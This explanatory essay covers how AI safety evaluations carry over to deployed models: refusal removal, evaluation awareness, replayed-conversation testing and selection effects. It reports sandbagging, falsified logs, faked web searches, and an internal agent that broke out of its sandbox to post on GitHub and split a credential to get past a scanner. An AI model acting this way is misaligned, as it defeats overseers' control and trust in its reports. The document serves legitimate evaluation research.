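A score below a threshold is less reliable evidence of what a model can do, because refusals can lower the score. One test asks the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses but get past the screening that gene synthesis companies do. Even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires the model to meet all five criteria for all 10 pathogens. A model that could do this but had a 5% chance of refusing on each pathogen would complete all 10 without a refusal only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

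Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one pathogen, and occasional refusals can't explain such a large shortfall. A bigger problem is that Anthropic doubts the test's results show whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to retire the test.

### Differences that refusals don't explain

The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier stage of training than the released model, and the two may differ in judgement as well as in refusals. Red teamers found that the helpful-only version offered overoptimistic plans, made errors of scale and gave yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the released model too, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

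One of the company's main conclusions is that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. Its reasons include poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. If these faults are worse in the helpful-only version than in the released model, the released model may be closer to the threshold than the red teaming suggests. The automated tests on the final model are only a partial check, because designing RNA sequences doesn't test whether a model can spot the flaws in a long plan.

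Sandbagging would also make a model look less capable than it is, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged more than the ordinary version when a prompt gave it a conflicting goal. Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in Opus 4.6, and the blogger Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of the check in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests, covering the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

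If a model sandbagged in one transcript out of 1,000, a sample of this size would have a 63% chance of including an example. If only the helpful-only snapshot sandbagged at that rate, and it supplied a quarter of the sample, the chance would fall to 22%. Sandbagging that rare would hardly change an average score, so the sample is large enough for its purpose. The grading is weaker because Sonnet has to recognise a deliberate error, which may be difficult if the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it.

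Test settings can move scores as well. Anthropic recently changed its test of virology questions with images so that newer models could use their settings for thinking and effort. The change reversed the order of two models:

| Model | Old version of the test | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and both models still score far above the expert average of 0.221. But a difference of three or four points between a helpful-only model and a deployed one would be just as hard to interpret unless both ran under the same settings. For agents, those settings include the available tools and the token limit. On ExploitBench, simply telling Mythos 5.1 to keep trying raised its average score.

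Tools also affect the results of trials with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2 on two research problems. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular product interfaces and tools, and not necessarily to the model. A group with better software might have got more from the same model.

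### The safety gap in open-weight models

Outsiders can't test a helpful-only Claude unless Anthropic gives them access, but they can alter an open-weight model and compare it with the original. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues did this at FAR.AI with 10 models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). Five were Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

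The researchers measured ability and compliance separately. For ability, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks but are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The researchers also checked which of the four letters had the highest probability of starting the model's answer, so they got a usable choice even from a model that would have refused.

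For compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous questions with the help of another language model and measured how often each model answered. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in this number before and after removing a model's refusals. The researchers tried removing them deliberately in two ways, by abliteration and by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also fine-tuned models on 50 or 1,000 harmless examples to see whether a well-meaning developer might weaken refusals by accident.

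On the biology questions, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals barely changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while the altered models answered up to 95%. The effective dangerous capability of most original models therefore stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, but that of the altered models grew with size. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because it complied more often than the other original models. In the Qwen family, the gap between original and altered models also widened with size.

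Much of this follows from the larger models knowing more. If every original model complied 5% of the time and every altered model 95%, the gap would be 0.90 times accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.77 for the largest. A tester who looked only at the originals would find them all about equally safe and would miss how much more the larger ones could do for someone who removed their refusals.

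Raw accuracy overstates the small models' knowledge, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. A standard correction for guessing lowers 55% to 40% and 85% to 80%. The largest Llama's corrected score is about twice the smallest's, and corrected scores rise more steeply with model size than raw scores do.

The direction of the result is more dependable than any particular value. The product is only a proxy for danger, since answering a harmless multiple-choice question correctly is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the figure will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones. They tested only two model families, both with conventional refusal training, and couldn't abliterate the largest Llama on their hardware.

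The study also found that fine-tuning damaged the models' written answers in a way the multiple-choice scores hadn't shown. On 100 harmless trivia questions, a judge model typically rated the fine-tuned Llamas' answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals'. The loss was smaller in larger models, and abliteration caused almost none. Tests of a fine-tuned model can therefore show fairly accurately what the original knows but underestimate how well it would write out a plan.

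The 10-to-30-point loss came from a quick method that used very few examples, so it may not apply to the helpful-only models that large developers make. A developer could check by giving the helpful-only and released versions the same harmless tasks, where refusals should not affect the results, and comparing their scores.

### Training for the worst case

Removing refusals reveals the ability a model already has. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to increase its ability to do dangerous work.

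Before OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company used reinforcement learning to make the models as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the models practised tasks related to creating threats and could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they practised hacking exercises that involve finding a hidden flag.

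The resulting models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of danger in both fields. They were at most marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models of the time. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is a harder test than a helpful-only score, and few attackers would have had OpenAI's expertise in training its own models. But it measured only what one team could achieve with 2025 methods. OpenAI can't recall the weights, so someone can repeat the exercise later with better methods and more computing power. For a closed model such as Astra, this sort of training is possible mainly if the weights leak or its developer offers fine-tuning to customers.

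### Publishing results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) argue that companies should publish results from both before and after safety mitigations, because either can mislead by itself. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities only because it refuses is still dangerous whenever its refusals fail.

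*Mind the Mitigation Gap* illustrates this with four models from that period. The researchers had no access to versions without safety training, so they measured knowledge with harmless multiple-choice chemistry questions. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
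|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance rates, but o1 knew much more chemistry, so it would have been more useful to an attacker who got past its refusals. GPT-4o knew as much chemistry as o1 and complied often. The researchers chose their cut-offs for concern, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, purely for illustration, and the exercise provides little evidence about whether any of these models could help build a weapon.

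Companies' reporting practices varied widely. OpenAI published results for o1 from before and after safety measures were applied. Anthropic reported the capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and left out results with safeguards. Google reported only on the finished version of Gemini 1.5. Meta included a single vague sentence about weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

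In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards and reports weapons tests that used it. The card also covers how the safety-trained model handles harmful requests and how well the classifiers withstand attack. But these results mostly come from different tasks, so readers can't subtract one from another to measure how much protection the safeguards add.

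Some published figures that resemble before-and-after comparisons come from two different models. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled". The difference between these scores doesn't measure the effect of safeguards, because the models differ in other ways too. The Terminal-Bench scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do compare two versions of the same model, but both versions kept their trained refusals, so the scores can't show the effect of those refusals.

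Some tests also fall between the helpful-only model and the complete product. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, it kept the model's safety training but left off the extra safeguards it uses in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in that comparison. This result describes the safety-trained model by itself, not its raw ability or the product. To separate the effects of refusals and safeguards, a company would need to score the helpful-only version, the safety-trained model by itself and the complete product on the same tasks. The difference between the first two scores would show the effect of refusals, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of the safeguards.

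Running everything three times would be expensive for trials that need experts, but much less so for automated tests. Detailed scores could also tell attackers which models are worth targeting. Bowen and colleagues partly address this by asking companies to disclose both sets of capabilities to approved government bodies, with standard test methods and a minimum level of detail for the public. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* suggests that companies could, at minimum, tell the public whether a model exceeds danger thresholds set in advance.

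External evaluators already test model versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, under the framework that Anthropic uses to comply with California's AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Evaluators could best check a company's claims if they could run the helpful-only version and the released version on the same tasks, with the same tools and token budget.

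## When findings about behaviour carry over

A capability result carries over fairly easily because one success is enough to establish it. If a model writes a working exploit under some prompt, its weights contain what the task requires, and anyone else who runs them may be able to get the same result. Findings about propensity carry over less easily. They usually describe how often a model does something nobody asked for, and that rate depends on the model's weights, its instructions and safeguards, the tasks people give it, and whether the situation seems real to it.

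### How the mix of tasks changes the rate

A model's overall misconduct rate is an average over the kinds of situation it meets:

M = Σ qₛ · mₛ

Here qₛ is the share of sessions that involve situation s, and mₛ is the model's misconduct rate in that situation. Training and safeguards change mₛ, while the people who use or test the model determine qₛ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misbehaves on 10% of impossible tasks and 0.5% of all others. OpenAI's models have never solved 22% of the tasks in ExploitGym. If a test contained that share of impossible tasks, the overall rate would be

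0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 0.5% ≈ 2.6%

In a product where only 1% of tasks are impossible, the same agent would misbehave in about 0.6% of sessions, less than a quarter of the test rate.

The mix of tasks also affects which fixes matter. Eliminating misconduct on impossible tasks would remove 85% of all misconduct in this test but only 17% in the product.

OpenAI reported that its production harness and prompt cut misconduct a hundredfold. If safeguards had the same effect in both situations, the product's rate would fall to about 0.006%, which is still about 600 cases in ten million sessions.

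Published figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT model from March 2026, show how much a model's test results can differ from its behaviour in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compares the model's results in OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts with its later record in ChatGPT. The last column gives the ratio of the two rates.

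| Type of disallowed content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT | Test rate ÷ ChatGPT rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single conversion factor would turn the test results into forecasts. Violence had the second-highest failure rate in the test but was much rarer in ChatGPT than sexual content. The model passed every difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still failed on that subject in use. OpenAI warns in the model's system card that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic, because it built the test around cases that its earlier models had handled badly.

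If testers published a separate rate for each kind of situation, a company could weight those rates by its own mix of tasks. But this would work only for situations that the test included.

### How weights and instructions change the rate

Later training can change a model's behaviour much more in some situations than in others. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares the released o3 with a version saved late in its capabilities training, before any safety training, and reports opposite results on two of the tests.

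In one scenario, a model recording measurements finds values above a permitted limit and has an incentive to falsify the log. The rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% in the earlier version to 0.7% in the released one. In the other scenario, a model learns that scoring well on a set of questions will have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing some of its abilities. Misconduct, mainly sandbagging, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

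Predictions about the released version based on the earlier one would have overestimated falsification by a factor of 136 and underestimated sandbagging by a factor of six. This is some of the clearest evidence against assuming that a research model is simply a worse-behaved copy of the product. The comparison doesn't show which part of the later training caused either change.

Instructions can change a model's behaviour a lot even when its weights stay the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3.4% of cases on the log test when its prompt gave it a weakly worded goal, and in 21% when the wording was strong. Because the rate depends on the prompt, a company that wants to apply these figures to its product needs to know how strongly its own prompts push the model towards a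 goal.

### Possibility, frequency and cause

People often use the same incident to argue that a behaviour is possible, that it is common, and that a particular kind of training caused it. These claims need different evidence, and they carry over under different conditions.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face intrusion shows that the weights of a public model can produce such an attack. The finding carries over to a product with the same weights if the product gives the model the necessary tools and access. For a model with different weights, the case is only a reason to test for the behaviour.

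Many alignment tests look for what models could do. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said its part in a joint exercise with OpenAI was meant to find the most concerning actions that models might try to take, and that it was less concerned with how likely the opportunity to take them would be in the real world. Testers who search for the worst behaviour will see it more often than customers do.

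A test that finds no misconduct can't show that misconduct is impossible. If a model behaves well in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its misconduct rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 such runs, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100,000 cases in ten million sessions. This limit applies only to the situations in the test.

The measured frequency of a behaviour carries over to another setting only if nearly everything matches: the weights, instructions, safeguards, mix of tasks and the model's view of its situation. Comparisons between models are somewhat more dependable because both models face the same test, but a different test can reverse their order. For example, Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work but worse on AISI's simulated attacks.

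Showing what causes a behaviour requires two versions of a model that differ in only one respect. Wang and colleagues came close to this in their experiments on GPT-4o with and without safety training, but their finding that safety training made little difference held only for supervised fine-tuning.

The direction of a causal effect may carry over to other models even when its size doesn't. Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments gives other developers good reason to expect that rewarding models for cheating will make them behave worse, though how much worse depends on the environments and the rest of the training. Most real incidents don't provide such a comparison, so they are strong evidence that a behaviour can happen but only weak evidence of its cause.

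### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can make its behaviour in tests better or worse than in real use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the sessions it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 90% of a laboratory's tests, the laboratory will measure a rate of 1.9%. If it misclassifies only 5% of customers' sessions as tests, its rate with customers will be about 9.6%. The laboratory would underestimate the customer rate by a factor of five even if it had matched the tasks, prompt and safeguards exactly.

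In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI found that a model's awareness of being tested can grow without anyone training for it. They examined a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities and included no alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that during this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test, so it hadn't just started saying this everywhere.

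Metagaming, the broader habit of reasoning about grading or monitoring, also increased on both alignment and capability tests, and longer reasoning didn't explain the increase. Awareness also depended on incentives. In the sandbagging test, it rose significantly when a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block it.

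Later models have continued to notice tests. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 recognised an alignment test in 14% of samples and reasoned about grading in 48%, and concluded that the model might behave better in the tests than elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and that the model didn't always put it into words.

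Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models notice that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may notice a test without writing this down, and that outside researchers often see only part of its reasoning.

Researchers can instead show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

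Some of what a model picks up in such an exercise may have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that transcripts of real use looked more or less test-like depending on which model had written the replies. Every model they checked this on rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. They also found that questions that worked well on one model could work poorly on another.

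Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that models answer the question honestly, which nobody has tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model had recognised the test while working. The real level of awareness probably lies between what models mention unprompted and what they can work out when asked, which is a wide range for current models.

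### How much awareness changes behaviour

A model can detect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether this awareness affects behaviour, researchers reduce it and see whether the behaviour changes. They usually reduce it by steering, which means adjusting the model's activations along a direction linked to the idea of being tested.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model whose behaviour in tests was already known, because the researchers had trained it to add type hints (optional annotations in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model behave during evaluations as it would in deployment. This is good evidence that steering can work, though a deliberately planted coding habit may be easier to switch off than habits a model learns in ordinary training.

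On commercial models the effects have been smaller or less consistent. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Reducing Opus 4.6's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some misconduct, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, but had little effect on other tests. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Opus may behave worse in real use than in tests, or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

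*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites other work that found small effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour. In one study of 25 models, only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they thought they were being observed. Another found that explicit remarks about being tested had little influence on what models did.

Outside evaluators have sometimes treated the problem as more serious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

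Most of the measured effects are modest, so the evidence doesn't support dismissing every good result as an act. But an average across many prompts can hide a large change in the few situations where misconduct would benefit the model, which are the ones that testers of agents care about most. Steering also can't settle the question if it mainly stops a model from mentioning the test. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's method did less to reduce Opus 4.6's unexpressed awareness of being tested than the awareness it expressed.

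### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by testing new models on real conversations, and published a first version of this method in December 2025. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method removes the assistant's last reply from a real conversation and has a different model write a new one. The conversation looks real because everything before the new reply comes from the original.

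In the larger study from June 2026, Williams and colleagues tested whether having a new model continue old conversations could predict how often it would misbehave after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. For each release, they took conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next reply, and used graders to count misconduct in 20 categories. After the release, they applied the same graders to real traffic.

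The strongest part of the study concerns GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect.

When the true rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's difficult prompts. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

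A high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. A tougher comparison is with the guess that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than this guess in 11 of 20 categories, but it did no better overall on the test that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance. It was more useful where behaviour had changed substantially, and was more accurate in eight of 11 such categories. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, but they don't know beforehand which they are.

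The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the test setup and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A mismatch in tools can therefore make a forecast inaccurate even when the test uses the right weights and real user requests.

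For ordinary chat, the tests largely solved the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of rebuilt ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of rebuilt ones, compared with 62% of tests for scheming.

These results apply to a limited part of what OpenAI's models do. The main study left out Codex, the API, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and it evaluated only one new reply at a time. The misconduct in July, by contrast, developed over hours or days of work with tools.

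To extend the method to agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another model imitate the results of tool calls. They gave this imitator the original session, a copy of the code and other records. A model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator lacked the extra material, the judging model chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This shows that simulated tools can be convincing, but it provides little evidence of how well such tests predict rare attacks.

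Any method based on ordinary traffic can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Developers therefore still need artificial tests that deliberately put models in dangerous situations. Those tests can find failures that replayed conversations would miss, but they can't show how often customers will encounter them.

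Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for rough checks of a company's claims about chat, but nobody has validated this version for agents.

### Release as a filter

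Companies choose which models to release partly by how the models behave in tests, so released models are not a random sample of the models inside a laboratory.

As an invented example, suppose half of a company's candidate models break rules in 1% of sessions and half in 10%. The company runs 50 tests on each model and releases only those that never break a rule. The better models pass 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and the worse ones pass 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). On average, the released models break rules in about 1.1% of sessions, and the models held back do so in about 7.4%.

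This kind of selection makes inference unreliable in both directions. Good behaviour in a company's released models doesn't show that its unreleased models behave well, because the company may have held those back for behaving badly. Bad behaviour in a model the company held back may also be weak evidence about its products.

In a recent example, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already in public use, but that model's record could not have shown that GPT-6.1 Astra was safe to release. The test results for GPT-6.1 Astra also don't show that GPT-6 Astra has the same fault.

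A filter can only remove models that fail its tests. If the worse models in the example recognised the tests and broke rules in 1% of them, they would pass as often as the better ones. The released models would then break rules in 5.5% of real sessions on average. The company would see the same clean test results in both cases.

Repeated testing may make this worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that developers turn misconduct they catch in deployment into new tests, then train their models to do better on them. This could favour models that behave well only when they expect someone to be watching. It could also produce better models, and developers can't tell which has happened from the results of a test they have trained against.

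### Models that stay inside the company

Internal models can also do things that earlier models weren't persistent enough to try. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests hadn't detected.

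In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results on a programming benchmark only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stayed within their limits partly because they gave up when they met the same barrier, so findings about their behaviour could not carry over to a model that kept trying.

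In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces, rejoined them when the program ran, and openly wrote that it did this to get past the scanner. A monitor that judged each step separately might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI paused the model, wrote new tests based on its failures, trained it to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. The company reports that models which improved on the new tests also behaved better in use. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI graded these results itself, but they suggest that test findings carry over better to real use when the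 tests copy the length and conditions of the work.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would run alignment evaluations throughout a model's life, including on models it never releases. Its plan covers experimental versions used only for research, training or testing, and models that act as teachers in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on an older one's outputs. Bad behaviour in a teacher could carry over to a public model even if the teacher is never released. In the plan, OpenAI doesn't say how often it will run these tests or what result would stop it from using a model.

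Outside evaluators need access to the model versions that suit their tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for signatories to give evaluation teams access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. This makes sense for capability tests. But a helpful-only version behaves differently from the version people will use, so to test propensity, evaluators also need the latter, with and without its safeguards.

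The Code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Broadly, the company must show that the new model does no better on relevant capability benchmarks and that the company knows of no difference, including in propensities or mitigations, that would be likely to increase the risk. These benchmarks can support only the first condition, because a later version of o3 sandbagged more than an earlier one, and a company that hadn't repeated the behavioural test on the later version would not have known of the difference.
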